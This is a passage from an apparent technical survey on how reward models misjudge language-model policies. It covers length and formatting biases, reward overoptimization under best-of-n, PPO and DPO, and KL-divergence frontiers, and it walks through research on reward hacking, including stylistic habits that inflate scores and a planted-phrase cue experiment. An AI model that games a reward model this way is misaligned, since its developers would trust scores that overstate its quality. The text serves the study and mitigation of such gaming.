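The mismatch degree runs from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1. For the SimPO model against GPT-4o-mini, the Arena ratings imply that people would prefer the SimPO model about 42% of the time. The five reward models had mismatch degrees of 0.162, 0.508, 0.528, 0.554 and 0.639. The highest is for a Skywork reward model, whose scores imply a win rate of about 79%. The formula drops the sign of the error, so 0.162 could mean a win rate of either 51% or 33%.

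Zhu and colleagues chose this pair for its high mismatch, so these figures are not typical of all policies. Against the same reference, the Skywork reward model had a mismatch of only 0.032 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.088 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The mismatch was 0.155 for Gemma-2-9b-it, the model used to make the SimPO version, so fine-tuning on preferences raised it about fourfold. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models with answers on AlpacaEval, the top 60 included many other preference-optimized models of around 7 billion parameters. Most have no Arena rating, so nobody can check how closely their high scores match human rankings.

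The correction adds a constant $\Delta$ to every score of the overrated policy, chosen so that the average of $\sigma(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R)$ matches $P$. If the gap between the two answers were the same on every prompt, moving the win rate from 79% to 42% would take a $\Delta$ of about −1.65 points. $\Delta$ estimates the differential bias between the two policies, but computing it requires the overrated policy's Arena rating. Developers comparing two new checkpoints don't have Arena ratings for them, and if they did, they wouldn't need the reward model for the comparison.

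Retraining the reward model with the correction is more useful. Zhu and colleagues had both policies answer 20,000 prompts, applied $\Delta$, labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained the reward model on these labels for one epoch. The Skywork reward model's mismatch fell from 0.639 to 0.03, mostly by design, since the labels came from the same pair of policies. Its win rates also moved closer to the Arena's for two policies not used in the retraining, which is better evidence of improvement. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors in answers written in different styles, its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. The reward model that started with a mismatch of 0.162 gained nothing. Training the Skywork model on real Arena votes instead left the mismatch at 0.459 and lowered its RM-Bench accuracy to 60.4%, perhaps because those votes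 include few comparisons with the overrated policy.

The bias also varied by type of prompt, so a single constant can't describe it accurately. The mismatch was 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning prompts and 0.89 on factual questions. A prompt set with more factual questions would therefore have favored the SimPO model even more.

### The limits of Arena ratings

Arena ratings summarize votes on prompts that Arena visitors type, while the reward scores came from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so some of the mismatch could reflect real differences in how well a policy handles the two sets. Arena ratings also change over time. Between two dates, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 43 points and the SimPO model's by 62, which raises the SimPO model's expected win rate against GPT-4o-mini from about 42% to 45%. That change is small compared with the gap to the 79% win rate from a reward model, and retraining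 with the new ratings gave almost the same RM-Bench accuracy.

A more serious limitation is that voters may favor the same superficial features that reward models score highly. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, included a scorer that always picks the longer answer. In a sample of 16,038 Arena comparisons, it agreed with 59.8% of the votes that weren't ties. Longer answers are often more complete, so this doesn't prove that voters were wrong. But on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, all from the same language model, the length scorer picked the correct answer only 46% of the time, and 31% of the time on programming problems. A reward model trained on such votes could match Arena rankings partly by learning the voters' preference for longer answers, and the match alone wouldn't show this.

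### Features that raise scores without raising quality

The SimPO model's high scores came partly from its formatting. In the pairs the Skywork reward model labeled before the correction, preferred answers contained 2.38 times as many emojis as rejected ones and 1.25 times as much bold text. After the correction, these ratios were 0.61 and 0.87. Preferred answers were about 5% longer both before and after, so length explains little here. Zhu and colleagues think most of the bias comes from stylistic habits too subtle to list. A correction based on win rates can reduce this bias without identifying the habits, but it can also overcorrect, and nobody has shown that 0.61 is closer to the right ratio for emojis than 2.38.

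The most direct way to measure one feature's effect on the score is a paired edit, in which the researcher changes only that feature of an answer and scores both versions. The edit might turn a paragraph into a list, delete "I think" to make the tone more confident, or add a sentence agreeing with an opinion the user expressed. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, the average change in score is error. Multiplying that change by the difference in how often two policies use the feature gives the feature's share of the differential bias. Length is harder to test this way because it is difficult to make an answer much longer without changing what it tells the reader.

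In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set, so the phrase was a good predictor of human choices there. In the test set they added it to 30% of both, so it predicted nothing. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate under these conditions than when trained and tested on clean data. The drop for their own design, CausalRM, was 1.7 points. CausalRM splits the network's internal summary of an answer into two parts, computes the reward from only one of them, and trains the other to contain no information about preferences.

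The planted-phrase experiment by Yang and colleagues mainly shows that a reward model will learn a meaningless cue if the training data contain one. They describe it as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. But a stock opening phrase isn't agreement with anything the user said, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly ordinary reward models favor flattery.

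Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used another test, which requires no editing. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, they sorted the pairs in RewardBench, a standard set of labeled comparisons, by whether the better answer had more or less of some feature than the worse one. A reward model that relies on the feature will be less accurate on pairs where the better answer has less of it.

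| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer has more exclamation marks | Better answer has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| FsfairX (7B) | 95.1% | 77.9% | 90.8% | 71.1% |
| INF (70B) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 90.7% |

Length bias evidently varies widely between reward models. FsfairX is 17 points less accurate when the better answer is shorter, while the other two are about one point less accurate. All three are less accurate when the better answer has fewer exclamation marks. Unlike a paired edit, this comparison can't isolate the effect of length or exclamation marks, because the pairs in one group may be harder than those in the other.

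Longer responses can also get lower scores. Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and found that the ordinary reward models tended to score the longer ones lower. A developer can't know the direction of the bias without checking it on the kind of prompt used in the evaluation.

### Removing the effect of length

Length regression treats a score as the sum of two parts,

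$$r(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) + f(|y|)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The researcher estimates $f$ by fitting a curve to the scores of answers of different lengths, then subtracts it. The slope of the curve shows how strongly scores rise with length. However, the regression can't tell whether they rise because the reward model overvalues long answers or because the long answers in the sample are better, and subtracting $f$ removes both effects.

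Shinoda and colleagues tested a version called locally weighted regression, which fits a flexible curve instead of a straight line. RM-Bench has an "easy" split, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and a "hard" split, in which the wrong answer does. For FsfairX, the regression raised accuracy on the hard split from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the easy split from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with one towards plain answers. On RewardBench, where fewer pairs are built around style, the same correction raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%.

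A simpler penalty of 0.001 points per character changed less and did slightly better on RM-Bench, raising FsfairX to 73.0% overall. At that rate, a policy whose answers are 400 characters longer loses 0.4 points, about three times the 0.13 lead in the running example. Whether this is fairer depends on whether the extra text was useful.

Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then holds those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. This mostly avoids the losses that length corrections cause on the easy pairs, but it also corrects much less. FsfairX's accuracy when the better answer was shorter went from 77.9% to 78.0%, and its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split fell slightly. In one of the paper's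 examples, FsfairX scores a long, false explanation of autumn leaves above a short, true one, and the method reverses the order. The original scores were −3.0312 and −3.0468, which differ by about one rounding step in bfloat16, so the example shows something closer to a tie than a strong preference for style.

A developer comparing two finished policies can report the gap between their average scores with and without a length correction. If the same policy leads either way, length probably didn't decide the result. If the correction changes which policy leads, people need to read some of the longer answers and judge whether the extra text helps.

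### Ranking responses and ranking policies

Benchmarks for reward models usually report accuracy, the share of labeled pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Accuracy measures segment-level performance, but comparing language models depends on system-level performance, which is how well the reward model ranks the models themselves. Frick and colleagues measured both on the same Arena votes, which covered 20 language models. They ranked the 20 models by each reward model's choices and compared that ranking with the one from the human votes.

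They then tested how well the reward models work for training. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the highest-scoring answer and one other became a training pair for DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, along with three unmodified models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes on these models over six days. The table shows five of the nine reward models and the length scorer. The starting policy was rated 1178, and most ratings have a margin of error of about 10 points.

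| Scorer | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation over 20 models | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Rating of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 55.8% | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 45.8% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 54.0% | 1200 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 62.7% | 1172 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 54.5% | 1173 |
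| Length only | 59.8% | 0.34 | 6.1% | not tested |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B predicted single votes less accurately than a scorer that always chose the longer answer, but it ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model. Its errors mostly averaged out over the roughly 1,600 comparisons per model, while the length scorer's errors consistently favored models that write long answers.

The reward models ranked differently when they were used for training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best at ranking language models, but the policy trained with it was rated no higher than the starting policy. Across all nine reward models, the trained policy's rating has a correlation of about 0.7 with the reward model's accuracy on single votes, but about zero with its rank correlation over 20 models. A likely reason is that DPO used answers from only one language model, so the ability to tell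 strong models from weak ones did not help. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so accuracy may be a much better or much worse guide than it looks here.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest prompt categories predicted the trained policies' ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any domain where the reward model is weak. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' ratings.

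Frick and colleagues recommend accuracy as the best guide to a reward model. Their evidence supports this for choosing a reward model to train with, but not for choosing one to compare policies, where the third column of the table is more relevant.

### Accuracy and the policy that results

A simulation allows many more comparisons than an experiment with human voters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, using the gold scores as the correct answers. They also measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it optimized the proxy:

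$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J^*$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized for the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized in the same way for the gold reward model. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

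If a reward model's errors were independent Gaussian noise, this wouldn't happen, because accuracy would determine the result. At accuracy $a$, each point gained on the proxy would add an average of $\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$ points of true reward (here $\pi \approx 3.14$). That is 0.35 at 70% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%. Wen and colleagues found clear outliers when they plotted their best-of-$n$ results against this relation, so the errors must have had some structure that optimization could exploit. The errors of real reward models probably have more such structure, since Wen and colleagues made their reward models differ by reversing labels, while human annotators share preferences for things like length and formatting.

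Measuring accuracy with five answers per prompt instead of two raised its rank correlation with the outcome of PPO from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. For best-of-$n$, the type of prompt mattered more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.34 or less for accuracy on any other category. Measuring accuracy on answers from the policy about to be optimized did not consistently improve the prediction.

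Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested 113 reward models and found a closer relationship between benchmark scores and best-of-$n$ results, with a correlation of 0.87. On most of the benchmark's prompts, a reward model must find the one good answer among four. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. For the best-of-$n$ results, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from one policy on seven other benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following.

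The results for PPO were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. The exceptions were reward models built from a different version of the language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of these had top benchmark scores but improved the policy little. Even reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly with the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same base model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change this result.

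Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model. This advice is about training, and their experiments don't show whether a reward model from another family is also worse at comparing finished policies.

More recent work also tests reward models mainly by the policies they train. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with results from best-of-$n$ and PPO. It uses a policy of only half a billion parameters so that improvements reflect the reward model more than the policy's own ability. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) asks whether a judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of creative-writing pairs also trains a better policy. It distinguishes agreement on pairs of human stories from agreement on a changing policy's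 own outputs. It also warns that two judges can give a policy the same overall rating without agreeing on individual answers.

### Tests on whole systems

Most direct tests of how well automatic scores rank policies use LLM judges. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* reports that the best-known automatic rankings reach a rank correlation of about 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. The correlation depends on the prompts as well as the judge. Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts filtered from real user requests, always gave a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's prompts. A developer can make this improvement without a new reward model.

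A rank correlation doesn't show how large the errors are. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) measured their size by treating each of 20 Arena models in turn as new. Ten LLM judges compared answers from the models, and several statistical methods used these judgments to place the new model among the other 19, whose scores came from human votes. The most accurate method had a typical error of 0.182 on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 0.287 for a method that fits all the data jointly. An error of 0.182 would make one of two equally good models appear to win 54.5% of the time. That would matter little when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it could easily reverse two models that are next to each other in the ranking.

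The intervals around these estimates were also too narrow. They were supposed to contain the correct value 95% of the time, but the most accurate method's intervals contained the score from human votes for only 14 of the 20 models. The joint method's intervals were twice as wide on average, but they contained that score for only 15 models.

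## How training against a reward model inflates its score

A reward model that ranks existing language models well can still misjudge a policy trained to score highly on it. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including both good responses and ones the reward model overrates, so the policy's average score rises by more than its quality. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the score still rises while quality falls.

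### How selection picks up errors

Random errors are enough to inflate a score. In the earlier bell-curve example, the true reward and the reward model's error were independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If both average zero on the starting policy's responses, the average true reward among responses with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; s$$

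The fraction is 0.8, so a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better and 0.4 points overrated. The errors average zero over all responses, but they are positive on average over the responses that training favors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

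An error shared by every response does no harm here either, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes.

This inflation can reverse a comparison even if training never makes a policy worse. Suppose training policy A against the reward model raises its score by 2.0 points but its true reward by only 1.6. Policy B starts from the same model but is trained on better-written demonstrations, which raise its true reward by 1.7. Nothing in B's training favors this reward model's errors, so its score also rises by 1.7. A then scores 0.3 higher than B, although B is better by 0.1. Multiplying both gains by 0.8 would correct A's to 1.6 but lower B's to 1.36, so A would still lead.

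In this simple model, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly, but with real reward models it often falls eventually. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared reference summaries with summaries from policies that had optimized a reward model to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked them less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually its predictions correlated negatively with human preferences, so choosing among the most heavily optimized policies by score would have been worse than choosing at random.

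Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, observed part of the cause. They trained a policy against a proxy preference model and compared the proxy's preferences with those of a larger gold model as training went on. The proxy became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the proxy's training data.

### The gold-reward experiment

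Measuring these curves precisely with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

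The gold reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in average gold reward. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how much the policy gains early on, and $b$ describes how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

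Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

As an example, we assume a reinforcement learning run with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to $d$ in the experiments, so we also assume it equals $d$.

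| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 | 2.0 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0.00 | 7.4 |

A developer comparing the checkpoints at KL 4 and KL 25 would see scores of 2.0 and 5.0 and choose the later checkpoint, which is worse by 0.33. The differential bias between them is 3.33 points, ten times the true gap. At KL 54.6, the policy has the highest score in the table but is no better than when training started.

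Larger proxies delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization. Its gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

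A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on quality was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers in that data are always better, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will learn to write answers far longer than anyone wants. Independent random errors could explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls.

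One possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on new labels during training. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula predicts that the true reward will be higher by $b\,d \log k$. In the example, four stages would raise the true reward at KL 25 from 0.98 to 4.44. This estimate is probably too high, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for short stages. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization but helped less each time.

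Under methods like best-of-$n$, the true reward can rise and then fall, but Khalaf and colleagues describe three other possibilities: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The curve can turn at most once if the relationship between true and proxy reward turns only once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that extends this limit to any true reward, which is too general, because if the true reward rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, the best-of-$n$ curve can do the same. A developer who sees quality still improving at $n = 16$ therefore can't assume that it will improve at $n = 256$.

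The biggest limitation of the gold-reward design is that it uses a model in place of human judgment. In this experiment, the gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and those mistakes would count as quality. Gao and colleagues also point out that human labels can differ from what people really want.

### Methods that train no separate reward model

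Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained with DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained summarization models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, each with seven strengths of regularization towards the starting policy. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

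Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When regularization was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, and IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the experiments don't show that the logarithmic form is right.

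Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can minimize the training loss. Suppose the data for one prompt contain two comparisons of the same two responses, and each response wins once. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of these two responses. If the starting policy makes them equally likely, a policy that produces each half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that produces each 1% of the time and a third response, which nobody has evaluated, the other 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift a lot of probability to unevaluated ones without affecting the loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that these methods regularize the policy only on responses from a fixed dataset, not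 those it now produces.

A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will score a DPO policy fairly just because the policy never trained on that model's scores. If both were trained on the same preference data, they may have learned the same misleading patterns. A similar effect may explain the high scores of the SimPO model that human voters ranked much lower.

Online DPO uses a judge during training to pick the better of two new responses from the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used this method to train story-writing policies with judges that write their verdicts as text. A gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labeled pairs of stories to train smaller judges. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold labels more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained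 with the immediate judges peaked higher on the gold evaluator's ratings. Policies trained with the immediate judges fell an average of 60 Elo points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained with the reasoning judges.

In one run, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and ended at 501. A policy trained by the same judge before the judge was fine-tuned ended at 542. Stopping a judge's training early could also help. A checkpoint that agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later one that agreed 82.3% of the time.

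However, the gold evaluator's scores may also be misleading. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint of an immediate judge's policy began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing. When a different language model compared the two kinds of policy, it chose the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the difference.

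### How much improvement the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of responses are suitable for any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy to move up to a certain KL divergence from its starting point. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

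$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The KL limit holds because raising the mean of a normal distribution by $m$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$, so a given divergence can raise the mean by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. The data limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and they provide no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the best of those $2pM$, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

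Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full order. Noisy labels change the constant but not the form of the result.

The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. If $p = 1$, the data limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. In this model, the KL divergence should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A policy that stays much closer to its starting point than this wastes some of the data, and one that moves much further risks overoptimization. For 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, $\log(pM)$ is about 12.6, but $p$ is unknown in practice, so the formula doesn't give a precise stopping point.

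To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, or 300,000 pairs in total. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then selected responses to 128 new prompts by best-of-$n$, from a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any $n$ and fitted four curves to the results. The table shows the share of variance each curve explained when the labels contained no noise.

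| Proxy, best-of-$n$ | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.972 | slightly lower | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, since the two are hard to tell apart over this range. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better, and the difference was significant. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-$n$ with a reweighting of the same responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

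These experiments mainly test the data half of the formula, because they record each proxy's peak instead of fixing the KL divergence. They add data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so they can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues didn't train policies on the proxy scores or use human labels, and list both as future work.

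The theory describes the best possible use of the data, so it predicts a plateau rather than a decline. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, which lowers the score of any response the data provide little information about. A policy that chooses responses using only those comparisons would have an average score equal to its expected true reward, with no inflation. Ordinary reward models lack this property, so their scores can keep rising after the policy has used all the information in the data.

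### Plotting reward against KL divergence

A method can reach a higher score just by training for longer or with a weaker penalty. To compare methods more fairly, researchers plot reward against KL divergence, which shows how much each method gains for a given distance from the starting policy. A plot of this kind takes five steps:

1. Train each method several times with different strengths of regularization.
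2. Save checkpoints throughout each run.
3. Have every checkpoint answer the same test prompts, and average the rewards.
4. Estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log probability ratios of the same answers.
5. Plot each checkpoint as a point, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The upper edge of a method's points is its frontier.

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they drew the frontier for PPO from runs with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. A method with a higher frontier at a given divergence gets more reward for the same amount of change. The plot doesn't show how a method performs at divergences its runs never reached.

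The meaning of the plot depends on which reward is on the vertical axis. With the proxy reward, the curves usually keep rising, and a higher curve may only mean that the method exploits the reward model better. The DPO plot avoided this problem by using the true reward. Tang and colleagues instead used an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model to compute win rates against a policy trained on the gold model's preferences.

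One study compared online and offline versions of IPO on four datasets. The online version trained on new responses from the current policy, labeled by a proxy preference model, while the offline version used a fixed dataset. Win rates for both rose and then fell as divergence increased. At equal divergence, the online version generally did better, and its peak was higher on every dataset. By contrast, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several offline losses and found that they peaked at similar heights and similar divergences.

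The KL divergence on the horizontal axis can also be unreliable. Tang and colleagues estimated each divergence from one response to each of 256 prompts. If the log ratios varied between responses with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error would be about 0.4. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the saved KL values had been smoothed and some were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The paper therefore doesn't use them to draw a precise frontier or set a safe limit on divergence.

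### When the curves cross

If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method ranks higher. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the divergence. Suppose method A has the coefficients from the earlier example, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and method B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$.

| | KL 4 | KL 7.4 | KL 25 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, true reward | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 1.36 at KL 7.4 |
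| Method B, true reward | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.59 at KL 28 |

A is better at KL 4 and B is better at KL 25. Averaging each curve over a range of divergences doesn't settle which method is better, because the answer depends on the range. Rafailov and colleagues found a real case in their 2024 experiments, when they added a length penalty to DPO. Standard training gave higher win rates at low divergence, while the length penalty helped only at higher divergence and didn't prevent overoptimization.

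The relevant part of the plot depends on the decision. A developer who must keep the policy close to its starting point, perhaps to preserve other abilities, should compare the methods at the largest distance allowed. A developer who can stop training at any point should compare the peaks, but finding them requires the true reward or a good substitute. For two finished policies, only their points on the plot matter, and a policy isn't worse for users just because it has moved further from its starting point.

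### Equal divergence, unequal inflation

Two policies with the same KL divergence may have changed in very different ways. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, and that a tiny, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of both optimization and overoptimization. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, and later reached a higher peak gold reward.

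KL divergence can be a very poor guide to score inflation when a rare response has an enormous score. Suppose the starting policy produces a particular nonsense response once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. A policy that produces it once in a hundred responses, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points on average. Its KL divergence is only 0.08. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4. The coverage bound reflects the change, because the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

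Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If extreme scores are common enough (the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed), some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. When the extreme scores come from errors, such a policy may be no better than the starting one. If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit, as long as it has no upper bound.

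Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear evidence of them. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but light tails don't rule out overoptimization if a model's errors depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues think they probably do.

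Inflation also depends on which reward model a policy was trained against. Suppose two policies both have a KL divergence of 10, but one was trained against the reward model used to score them and the other against a different one. The first policy had far more opportunity to learn the scoring model's particular errors, so its score is probably more inflated.

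## Judging with a different reward model

The usual remedy for an inflated score is to train a policy against one reward model and evaluate it with another, held-out reward model. The held-out model plays no part in training or selecting the policy, so the policy has no chance to learn errors unique to it. The policy may still learn errors that the two reward models share.

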